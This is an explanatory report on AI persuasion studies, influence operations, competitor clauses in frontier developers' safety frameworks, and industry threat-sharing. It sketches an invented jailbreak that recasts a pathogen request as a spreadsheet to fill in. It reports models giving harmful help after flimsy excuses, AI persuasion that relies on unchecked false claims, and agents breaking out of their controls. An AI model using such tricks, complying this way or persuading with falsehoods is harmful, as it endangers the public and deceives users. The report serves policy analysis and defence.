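Neither study showed whether a chatbot is better at this than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested that in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy, chatted by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted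 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows, in points on the 100-point scale, how far each group moved opinion compared with the control conversations and how much further AI moved it.

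| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI but did not close it, and no individual did better than the average AI result.

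The gap between the AI and the coached debaters closed when the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. The slower AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This fits the earlier finding in *Science*, but it doesn't prove that making more claims caused the greater persuasion, because there were only 13 data points and speed and length changed together.

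The claims did not have to be true to persuade participants. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell when a partner was giving them false information. Someone spreading disinformation could use a model to produce plausible claims quickly and would lose little by not checking them.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation with an AI or a canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

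These effects faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed participants from the first three experiments, typically ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to give.

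### What influence operations have achieved

An influence operation is a covert, organised attempt to sway public opinion, often with fake accounts or false content. OpenAI investigates operations that use its models and grades their reach on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, now one of its investigators, devised in 2020. The scale follows how far the material travels:

| Category | How far the operation spreads |
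|---|---|
| 1 | Stays in one community on one platform |
| 2 | Reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading on any of them |
| 3 | Reaches several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Gets into mainstream media |
| 5 | Wins the support of celebrities or other prominent people |
| 6 | Leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or to a call for violence |

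OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, in May 2024, covered five from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. The operations used OpenAI's models to write and translate posts and to generate fake replies to their own posts. OpenAI rated none of them above Category 2 on the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures the impact of influence operations. An operation can fill a website with fluent text and still have almost no readers, because attracting an audience is harder than writing.

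The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the outcome of any major election by early 2025. It argued that looking only at election results misses a slower loss of trust in what people see and hear. That loss may be real, but it is much harder to measure, and no election result could disprove the claim that it is happening. The claim is therefore a weak basis for a rule that stops a model's release.

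The Breakout Scale was built for public posts and measures how far they spread, not whether they changed anyone's mind. An operation that held 50,000 private conversations with voters could be quite effective and still look like a failure on the scale, because nobody would share the conversations. This limitation matters more now than it did in 2024. Hackenburg and colleagues cite press and company reports that political campaigns and covert operations have begun to use AI for two-way text conversations.

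### From an experiment to an electorate

A campaign with the best model would still have to reach many voters to win an election. If it talks to a share *s* of voters and moves each of them by *e* points, average opinion moves by *s* × *e* points. With the immediate effect of 12.9 points found in the experiments, the campaign would have to talk to about 8% of voters to move the average by one point. In a country with 30 million voters, that is 2.3 million conversations of about 14 minutes each. With the effect that remained after ten months, it would have to talk to more than half of the electorate.

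Even this estimate overstates what the campaign would achieve, because the study's participants agreed to take part and were paid, whereas a voter can delete a message from a stranger. A one-point change in agreement with a policy is also not equivalent to a one-point change in the vote. The researchers did not test votes or spoken conversation. A rival campaign could also use the same models to argue the opposite.

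Other considerations make the danger greater. In a close race, a campaign could concentrate on undecided voters in a few districts during the final week, when the effect would have little time to fade before the vote. It could also talk to the same people repeatedly, though nobody yet knows whether that would make the effect last. People might learn to ignore arguments they recognise as AI-generated, but in studies so far, labelling messages as AI-generated has not reduced their effect.

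An outsider's main obstacle is reaching people. Developers already reach hundreds of millions of people every week through their chatbots, sometimes in conversations about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could sway an election by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Safeguards against malicious users would not prevent this, because the company itself would be misusing the model.

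The experiments suggest that developers can measure persuasion, which weakens one possible reason for leaving it out of a safety framework. They give less support to a threshold that would halt a release. A developer can block questions about growing a virus and lose little, but a model persuades largely by supplying a lot of relevant information, which is also what people want when they ask about tax policy or a medical treatment. Google's approach of testing for manipulation while calling its threshold exploratory fits this evidence better than OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion in its main framework. Regular published tests would at least let election officials see how persuasive the next model is before a campaign starts using it.

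## What safety frameworks say about rivals with weaker safeguards

A user who is refused by one model can try another, so the effectiveness of a developer's safeguards depends partly on its competitors. In their 2025 safety frameworks, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reserved some freedom to relax their own protections if a rival offered a comparable model without them.

### How a refusal loses its effect

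Suppose five equally capable models each independently refuse a harmful request 90% of the time. A user who tries all five fails only if every model refuses, so the chance of getting help is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If one developer raises its refusal rate to 99%, the chance falls to 35%. If all five do so, it falls to 5%. But if someone then releases an equally capable sixth model with no safeguards, the user is certain to get help.

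The benefit of one developer's improvement depends on the other four. Raising its refusal rate from 90% to 99% cuts the user's chance of getting help by 6 percentage points when the other models refuse 90% of the time, by 9 points when they refuse 99%, and by nothing once the sixth model exists. Developers have a reason to improve together, because each one's spending on safeguards does more good if the rest spend too. But when a rival won't cooperate, a developer has a reason to relax its own safeguards, because its filters would still cost money and block some honest scientists while stopping hardly any attackers.

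The assumption of independence is probably wrong, because developers train their models on similar text with similar methods, which would make the models tend to fail on the same requests. If all five always refused or complied together, the user's chance would stay at 10% no matter how many they tried.

An average refusal rate can also hide a weakness. Suppose half of all harmful requests are blatant and half are ambiguous, and each of the five models refuses all the blatant ones but only 80% of the ambiguous ones. Each model's average refusal rate is 90%. But if the models' refusals are independent, a user who knows how to make a request ambiguous has a 67% chance of getting help from at least one of them.

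Real users can try each model more than once and learn from each refusal, though a developer may notice and ban them. Real models also differ in capability. A sixth model without safeguards does much less damage if its answers are poor, so the damage depends heavily on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

### The clauses of 2025

The three companies started from similar reasoning but attached very different conditions to it.

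| Company and date | When the clause applies | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own safeguards in that area | Confirm the facts rigorously, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, tell the public, stay more protective than the rival |
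| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols, or similar models are already widely available and have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks | Hold back from parts of its framework, or adjust the security it recommends | None attached |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Lower the safeguards it requires of itself | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, press the US government for regulation, stay more conservative than the rival |

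OpenAI set the strictest conditions, but they are weaker than they look. Relaxing a safeguard adds little to overall risk once an equivalent model without safeguards is on the market, so OpenAI can most easily keep its promise not to raise that risk when it would most want to use the clause. Its promise to stay more protective than the rival is firmer, but OpenAI only has to be more protective than the developer that triggered the clause, and almost any safeguard would achieve that if the developer had none.

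The trigger is also wider than OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* suggested. That announcement described a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but the framework also covers one that only develops it. In ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's internal safety group also takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce that this has affected a decision.

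Fortune reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. OpenAI had anticipated one objection, saying it would keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." Outsiders might still struggle to tell whether it had done so. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for leaving the required level of assurance vague, and a company can lower a vague standard without anyone noticing.

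Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that its recommended security levels would work only if the entire field applied them. The levels come from the research organisation RAND, which grades protection of a model's weights by how capable a thief it can stop. Google stressed the need for field-wide adoption of level 4, which it recommended for models that could fully automate AI research. This makes sense for theft, because a spy agency that cannot steal one company's weights may steal a rival's.

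Google's test for adjusting a security level is more troubling because it depends on whether similar models have "demonstrably" caused or contributed to severe risks. Someone who uses a model to plan a biological attack may take months to carry it out, and investigators may never learn which model helped. A lack of demonstrated harm soon after a release is therefore weak evidence that the release was safe.

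Anthropic put its clause in a footnote. It reasoned that if a reckless rival had already created a serious risk, its own models would add little to it. The promise to stay more conservative than that rival comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which compared its members' clauses in June 2025. Of the three developers, only Anthropic tied relaxing its safeguards to a campaign for regulation, which would address the cause of the problem. But it promised only to invest significantly in arguing for regulation, and a government could take years to act.

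### Fixed and moving baselines

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the other three members of the Forum, had no comparable clause, but they measured risk against baselines that change as new tools appear. Microsoft counted open-weight models among those tools, and Meta counted other frontier models. A rival's model without safeguards would therefore reduce the risk that their own models appeared to add.

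The Frontier Model Forum calls the resulting danger "risk creep". Suppose a developer may release a model if it adds no more than 5% to the prevailing risk, and every new model adds 2%. If the baseline is updated after each release, every model passes. After ten releases the risk has risen by about 22% (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22), and after 35 it has doubled, though no one has broken the rule. If the baseline were fixed at the start, the third release would be blocked because it would bring the total increase to 6%.

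The Forum warns that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that no company may be able to maintain one for long without common standards. Another problem is that some risks change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, for example, biological weapons may become easier to make even if no one releases another model.

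In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI decided whether a model was dangerous enough to need safeguards by comparing it with a baseline from a fixed date, but they let rivals' conduct influence how strong those safeguards had to be. This is better than using a moving baseline for both decisions, because a company that decides to do less about a danger still keeps an honest record of it. Anthropic retains part of its fixed baseline in its current policy, under which it measures a model's help with novel weapons against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

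The Forum suggested that developers could promise to keep their standards at least as strict as the prevailing baseline and share enough about their safeguards for others to do the same. This would keep standards from falling only if the baseline came from the more careful companies. If the baseline were the weakest standard in use, any new developer with weaker safeguards would lower it.

### What the companies say now

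OpenAI's clause is still in force, because the company has not yet published its rewritten framework.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) describes the safety of frontier models as a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they contribute. The company argues that some safeguards will protect society only if all relevant developers provide similar protection. In its normal test for releasing a model, Google also considers comparable models, reasoning that a release probably adds little risk if those models have few safeguards. It may likewise judge its security for a model's weights adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. Google may therefore only have to equal a rival, whereas OpenAI's clause requires OpenAI to do better than the rival.

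Anthropic has changed its position the most. In its 2025 policy, it promised to withdraw a model or delete its weights if the model needed ASL-3 protections that the company could not provide, even through temporary measures. It also promised to pause training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

Anthropic removed this promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, issued in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member defended the change as an alternative to binding the company to a fixed course in advance. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, chief science officer Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

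Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

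The argument against pausing alone is strongest when several rivals are equally advanced, because one company's pause would barely delay the danger. It is weaker for a developer with a six-month lead, whose pause could delay the danger by about that long. The claim about lost research also depends on the company being unusually good at safety, which every developer has an interest in believing about itself.

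Anthropic promises that, as long as it believes it has a significant lead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If rivals have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them, delaying its own work if necessary. If a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay. The 2025 footnote, by contrast, let Anthropic lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival.

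Anthropic's two promises of delay offer limited protection against misuse because they apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. A model could help a novice make a known biological weapon without approaching that level. For that danger, Anthropic relies on its plan to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 regardless of what its rivals do. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a rival's conduct has triggered one of the commitments.

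Reactions to version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were mixed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the initial response as "rather negative" but notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi accused the company of giving up on hard commitments, but preferred that it do so openly rather than silently. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the old policy as binding.

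Critics have good reason to feel misled if employees told them the old pledge was unconditional. It never was, because a footnote let Anthropic lower the safeguards that the pledge depended on. Under the old policy, the company had to pause by default, unless it invoked an exception and acknowledged the risk. It has given up that default and now decides case by case, though it says it would strongly consider a pause even where its commitments don't require one.

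OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company has paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic has also postponed a release. Neither company waited for its rivals to do the same, so competition does not rule out every unilateral delay. But these pauses have been fairly short, and they followed incidents that embarrassed the companies. They are poor evidence of what either would do if a year's delay meant losing its position to a careless competitor.

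### Cooperation and racing in theory

Anthropic blames a collective action problem, in which each party does what seems best for itself and all end up worse off. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield examined this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which they wrote while working with OpenAI. Customers, courts and regulators normally give companies reasons to make safe products. The paper argues that competition could still lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, partly because much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product.

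Askell and colleagues identify five factors that affect whether companies cooperate, and a short calculation shows how they fit together. Suppose a company thinks its rival will keep strong safeguards with probability *p*. Let *R* be the value to the company if both are careful, *S* if it is careful alone, *T* if it cuts corners while its rival is careful, and *P* if both cut corners. Being careful pays if

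*pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* > *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*

Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other more (a higher *p*), gain more from shared success (*R*), lose less by being careful alone (*S*), gain less by cheating (*T*), or suffer more when all of them cheat (*P*). If *R* is 10, *T* is 8, *P* is 4 and *S* is 0, a company should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 67% likely to be careful too. Raising *S* to 3 lowers that threshold to 33%. If *T* is greater than *R* and *P* is greater than *S*, trust alone can't make cooperation worthwhile, and the payoffs have to change.

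A competitor clause can help. A company that may relax its safeguards later loses less by starting out careful, which raises *S*. A rival that gains customers by weakening its safeguards also cannot count on keeping its advantage, which lowers *T*. But if the company does relax its safeguards in response, the harm falls mainly on other people. The two companies may end up with the same market shares as before, while everyone else faces twice as many poorly protected models.

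Askell and colleagues suggest gentler ways to encourage cooperation. Companies could correct mistaken beliefs that their rivals won't cooperate, work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight, and reward high standards. These proposals mostly increase trust or the benefits of cooperation, so they would help most where companies want to be careful but fear being the only ones.

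Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a harsher situation in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

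If everyone knows everyone else's capability, the leader's safety level, *s*, depends on its lead, *d*. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between them. The runner-up therefore does better by cutting safety whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader keeps its own safety down to *d*/*e* to avoid being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 40%.

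More teams usually mean a smaller lead. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1), which is one third for two teams and one sixth for five. At maximum enmity, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind knows that cutting safety could win the race, while a team unsure of its position may hesitate to do so.

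The model concerns information about capability, so it does not imply that developers should keep their safeguards secret. The trust that Askell and colleagues want depends on knowing whether rivals are being careful. Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead resembles the leader's choice in the model, where a longer lead allows more safety.

The race model fits misuse only partly. It assumes that a single winner's safety decides the outcome, but an attacker can use the second-best AI model or the fifth, so the safeguards of companies that lose the race matter too. Safety also has commercial value, because a bank may pay more for an AI model that criminals cannot easily use against its customers. The race model's percentages depend on invented units, so it is best read as an account of how competition could weaken safeguards.

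### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's newer commitments both require a company to know how good its rivals' safeguards are. In the summer of 2025, the two companies tried to find out directly by running their own safety tests on each other's public models. They published the results on 27 August as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. To let the tests run, they relaxed some of the filters that normally surround the models, so the results mainly show what the models themselves had learned to refuse.

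Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, partly by having an AI system play the user in long simulated conversations. It found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more willing to cooperate with misuse than o3 or its own Claude models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with clearly harmful tasks, including making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks. Sometimes the simulated user only had to try again or give a flimsy excuse, such as doing research.

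When OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Neither company's models did better on everything, and o3 did well in both sets of tests.

o3 and GPT-4o, two models from the same company, differed more in their willingness to help with misuse than o3 and Claude did. A malicious user can choose an older model from a careful developer as easily as a new one from a careless developer, so a promise to be "more protective" than a rival means little unless it covers every model a company still offers. All these models are now more than a year old, and the tests left out filters and account monitoring, so the results do not show which company's products were safer in use.

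The exercise showed that rivals can find weaknesses in each other's models and publish them. Such testing is a much better basis for trust than a company's description of its own safeguards. But each company had to give a direct competitor access under looser restrictions than usual, and each chose its own tests. OpenAI could not have used the results to show that its safeguards were stronger than Anthropic's overall, which its clause would require it to do.

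### The costs of common rules

Common rules for every developer look attractive if competitor clauses are unstable and mutual tests are limited. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which developers must make a case that their models are safe, and whether that case is good enough. But such rules can entrench the companies that help write them. A large firm can afford classifiers, specialist testers and outside reviewers more easily than a start-up, so requiring them of everyone may shut out competitors whose models pose little danger. An agreement among rivals may also raise antitrust problems.

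Anthropic says the outside bodies should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. That is fair as long as those developers' models are also less capable. If a small company builds a frontier model and keeps its exemption, that model is like the sixth model in the displacement example. Rules based on a model's capabilities would avoid this better than rules based on company size.

Uniform safeguards also tend to fail together. Suppose all five developers in the example install the same filter, which blocks 99% of harmful requests and always gives the same result for the same request. A user who tries one harmful request on all five models has a 1% chance of getting help, compared with 5% if the filters were independent. But if someone finds a reliable jailbreak for the shared filter and posts it online, it will work on all five models. If the filters were different, some might still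 block it.

Developers can keep their safeguards varied by agreeing on how hard their models must be to misuse and letting each company choose its methods. Anthropic found lists of required controls too rigid and has moved in this direction by setting out the arguments a developer should make for future models. Variety makes oversight harder, however, because an inspector who could have checked five companies against one list has to understand five different systems to judge whether each is good enough.

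## The 2025 agreement to share information about threats

Developers can help each other without using the same safeguards. A company that finds a jailbreak can warn its rivals, and each can fix the problem in its own way. In 2023, leading developers promised the White House that they would share such information. On 28 March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement on how to share it.

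According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sharing is voluntary and open only to member firms. The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers. It also held trial briefings that alerted researchers at other firms to jailbreaks Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's threat reports. Because this material was already public, the briefings did not test whether the firms would share confidential information with each other.

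### What members can share

The agreement covers three categories of information. The first is vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak that reliably gets a model to answer questions about nerve agents. This category also includes data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the text used to train a model.

The second category is threats, which the Forum defines as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might share the internet addresses and false company names of a group that is trying to steal model weights. The definition would cover the GTG-1002 hackers, because they lied to Claude about who they were, but a spy who asks a chatbot to translate a phishing email may not have to manipulate the chatbot and so may fall outside it.

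The third category, capabilities of concern, covers abilities that could cause large-scale harm. For example, a developer might find that its new model is the first to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment. Once told, its rivals would know to run a similar test on their own models. This category includes autonomous behaviour, so it goes beyond misuse.

The Forum says the agreement covers key risks to national security and public safety, and it names CBRN and advanced cyber threats but not disinformation or fraud. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief the Forum published in May, defends this narrow scope. It argues that the recipients are building defences against these particular risks and are more likely to keep taking part if the information is useful to them.

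The brief also lists nine permitted uses for shared information, all of which concern safety or security. They include testing models, improving safeguards, detecting threats and conducting safety research.

### An invented example

The Forum has not described a real exchange in detail, so this example is invented. A tester at Firm A asks the company's model for help with a dangerous pathogen, and it refuses. She then lays out the same request as a half-empty spreadsheet and asks the model to fill in the missing cells, and it answers. The trick works on 30 of the 40 prohibited requests she tries.

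Firm A repairs its filter in two days and writes a report containing the trick, the 40 test prompts and the repair. The firm's lawyers delete the name and launch date of the unreleased model being tested, because rivals don't need them to fix the flaw. Firm A then sends the report to the safety team at Firm B through the Forum's confidential channel.

Attacks that work on one model often work on others, so Firm B runs the 40 prompts on its own model, and 12 of them succeed. It generates 5,000 variations, retrains its filter on them and checks that accountants can still get help with ordinary spreadsheets. A week after the discovery, none of the 40 prompts works on Firm B's model. Firm B might eventually have found the trick without help, so the report's benefit is the time it saved.

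The agreement permits all of these uses, but Firm B could not use the report to improve its spreadsheet product or to tell a hospital that Firm A's model is unsafe. Sharing is voluntary, so Firm A could have kept the discovery to itself. Nothing the Forum has published would require Firm B to fix the flaw or tell Firm A how it responded.

### What the Forum has reported

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Some members also use the channel to detect attempts to copy their models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

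The Forum wrote in February that the shared information had supported members' efforts to make their models safer. In May it said that sharing had led to concrete improvements across member firms, but it didn't describe any of them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the stronger claim reflects new results or only more confident wording.

The most specific product so far concerns dual-use prompts, such as a question about how a virus evades the immune system, which might come from a vaccine researcher or an attacker. The Forum used the agreement to develop documents on how models should respond to such prompts in biology and cybersecurity, along with datasets for testing the models. This is a sensible use of the agreement, because shared test prompts would let companies see where their models respond differently. If every developer sets different limits, researchers may find that one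 model answers a harmless question that another refuses, and attackers can pick the most permissive model.

In February the Forum also planned to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. Testifying in June, Meserole described the agreement as one among the Forum's members. In September the newest item under "Latest News" on the Forum's website was still the February update. No outside company has publicly joined, though a pilot could have begun in private.

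The agreement leaves out xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, among others. A jailbreak that all six members have blocked could still work on another company's model, and that company might not know about it. But the Forum has good reason to be careful about adding participants, because a collection of working jailbreaks is dangerous in the wrong hands and each new participant could leak it.

### Sharing, reporting and response

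People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" as if they meant the same thing. The Frontier Model Forum separates them in its May brief:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learn from each other and prevent harm | Keep an authority informed so that it can oversee safety | Contain the damage and recover |
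| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
| Direction | Between all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |

Suppose a criminal group uses a stolen password to start copying a model's weights. Cutting off the group's access is incident response. Any notice the law requires the developer to give a government agency is incident reporting. Warning other developers how the group got in is information sharing, and it would be just as useful if the group had failed.

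The Forum is concerned that badly designed rules could make these activities interfere with each other. If telling a rival about a near miss automatically created a duty to report it to a regulator, a company's lawyers might advise against telling the rival. Very broad reporting rules could also overwhelm an agency with minor cases. The Forum therefore wants rules that define precisely what must be reported, with voluntary channels for less serious events. It told a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in May that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

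The argument is reasonable, although it also suits the companies that fund the Forum, because narrow definitions mean fewer compulsory reports. Recent experience is a good reason not to rely on voluntary disclosure alone. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, OpenAI and other developers were often weeks or months late in disclosing incidents in which their agents broke out of their controls, and sometimes disclosed them only after independent researchers had found them. The companies may have warned each other sooner through the Forum, but the public cannot know. In November 2026 the task force discussed national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing information about cybersecurity.

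### Sharing centres in cybersecurity and AI

Cybersecurity has a much older system of information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. Most serve one sector, such as banking or healthcare. Members send in signs of an attack, and the centre's analysts look for patterns and warn the other members. If one hospital finds malicious software in its billing system, for instance, other hospitals can search for it before the attackers reach them.

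The Forum's channel works on a similar principle but has only six participants, which are unusual because they build the models that attackers use. Like a hospital, a developer wants to know which attack is coming, but it also wants to know which request its model should have refused. A bank or hospital that runs an AI agent needs some of the developers' knowledge too, but does not receive it through the Forum's private channel.

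The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI-ISAC to address this gap. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan assigned the Department of Homeland Security, the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to set it up. The centre would share information about threats to AI security, with the wider aim of reaching all the sectors that the government treats as critical infrastructure.

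The centre does not appear to have opened. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said it was the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). CISA's own position is also uncertain. Geller reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that the agency is missing from the president's task force and that experts think this could hamper its work with infrastructure operators.

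The government has moved faster on the narrower problem of software flaws that AI models find. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where AI developers, security firms and infrastructure operators coordinate work on these flaws. Its staff check that a flaw is real and decide which ones to fix first, and it is meant to keep companies from duplicating each other's work (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). CISA helps manage it (Mondaq, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*). Gold Eagle could help a power company repair its software, but it isn't designed to warn anyone that a chatbot has started giving out weapons advice.

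Meserole, who runs one of the existing channels, prefers them to new ones because building on trusted relationships is faster. He has a point, despite his stake in the matter. CISA had already published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities in January 2025 (CISA, 2025), before the government proposed an AI-ISAC. Extending the existing centres would probably reach hospitals and water utilities sooner than founding another one. But it would take money, and MS-ISAC, the centre for state and local governments, has been adjusting to changes in its federal support. Many of the governments it serves have fewer than five full-time security staff, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026), so they might struggle to act on more warnings.

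### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law aims to keep competitors from colluding at their customers' expense. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies can get into legal trouble without fixing prices. If two rivals tell each other when their next models will come out, each can feel safe charging more for its old ones, even if they never agree to do so.

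Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis, separates technical information about threats from information about how companies compete. Applied to some typical exchanges, its distinction works out roughly as follows:

| What one developer tells another | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak and how to block it | Low | It helps defence and has little to do with prices or output |
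| Internet addresses that an attacker uses | Low | Companies already share similar cyber threat data |
| An unreleased model can find serious software flaws | Uncertain | Rivals can prepare, but they also learn how advanced the model is |
| The model's launch date or training budget | High | Rivals could use it to adjust their own plans |
| "We will delay our release if you delay yours" | Very high | It limits what customers can buy |

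Sharing information about capabilities of concern, one of the agreement's three categories, therefore comes close to what competition law prohibits. A developer can reduce the risk by describing the danger without giving a launch date, sending the information only to safety staff and making its own decision about release. Mondaq recommends similar precautions and adds that companies should consider whether their cooperation shuts others out. This is another reason for the Forum to admit non-members, who could otherwise complain that six large companies keep useful safety information to themselves.

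An agreement between competitors can be unlawful even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competitive bidding because it feared that low prices would lead to unsafe work. AI developers who agreed to slow development for safety reasons would face a similar objection.

Developers want the government to say more clearly what they may share. Meserole requested guidance on export controls as well as antitrust law, since sending sensitive technical information to a foreign colleague can count as an export. He also wanted to know when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered to an agency.

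The companies already have some antitrust guidance. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A 2015 law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, exempted exchanges of cyber threat indicators from antitrust law. Stealing a model's weights is clearly an attack on a computer system, but the law may not cover every jailbreak, because a trick that gets biology advice from a chatbot may leave the system otherwise working normally.

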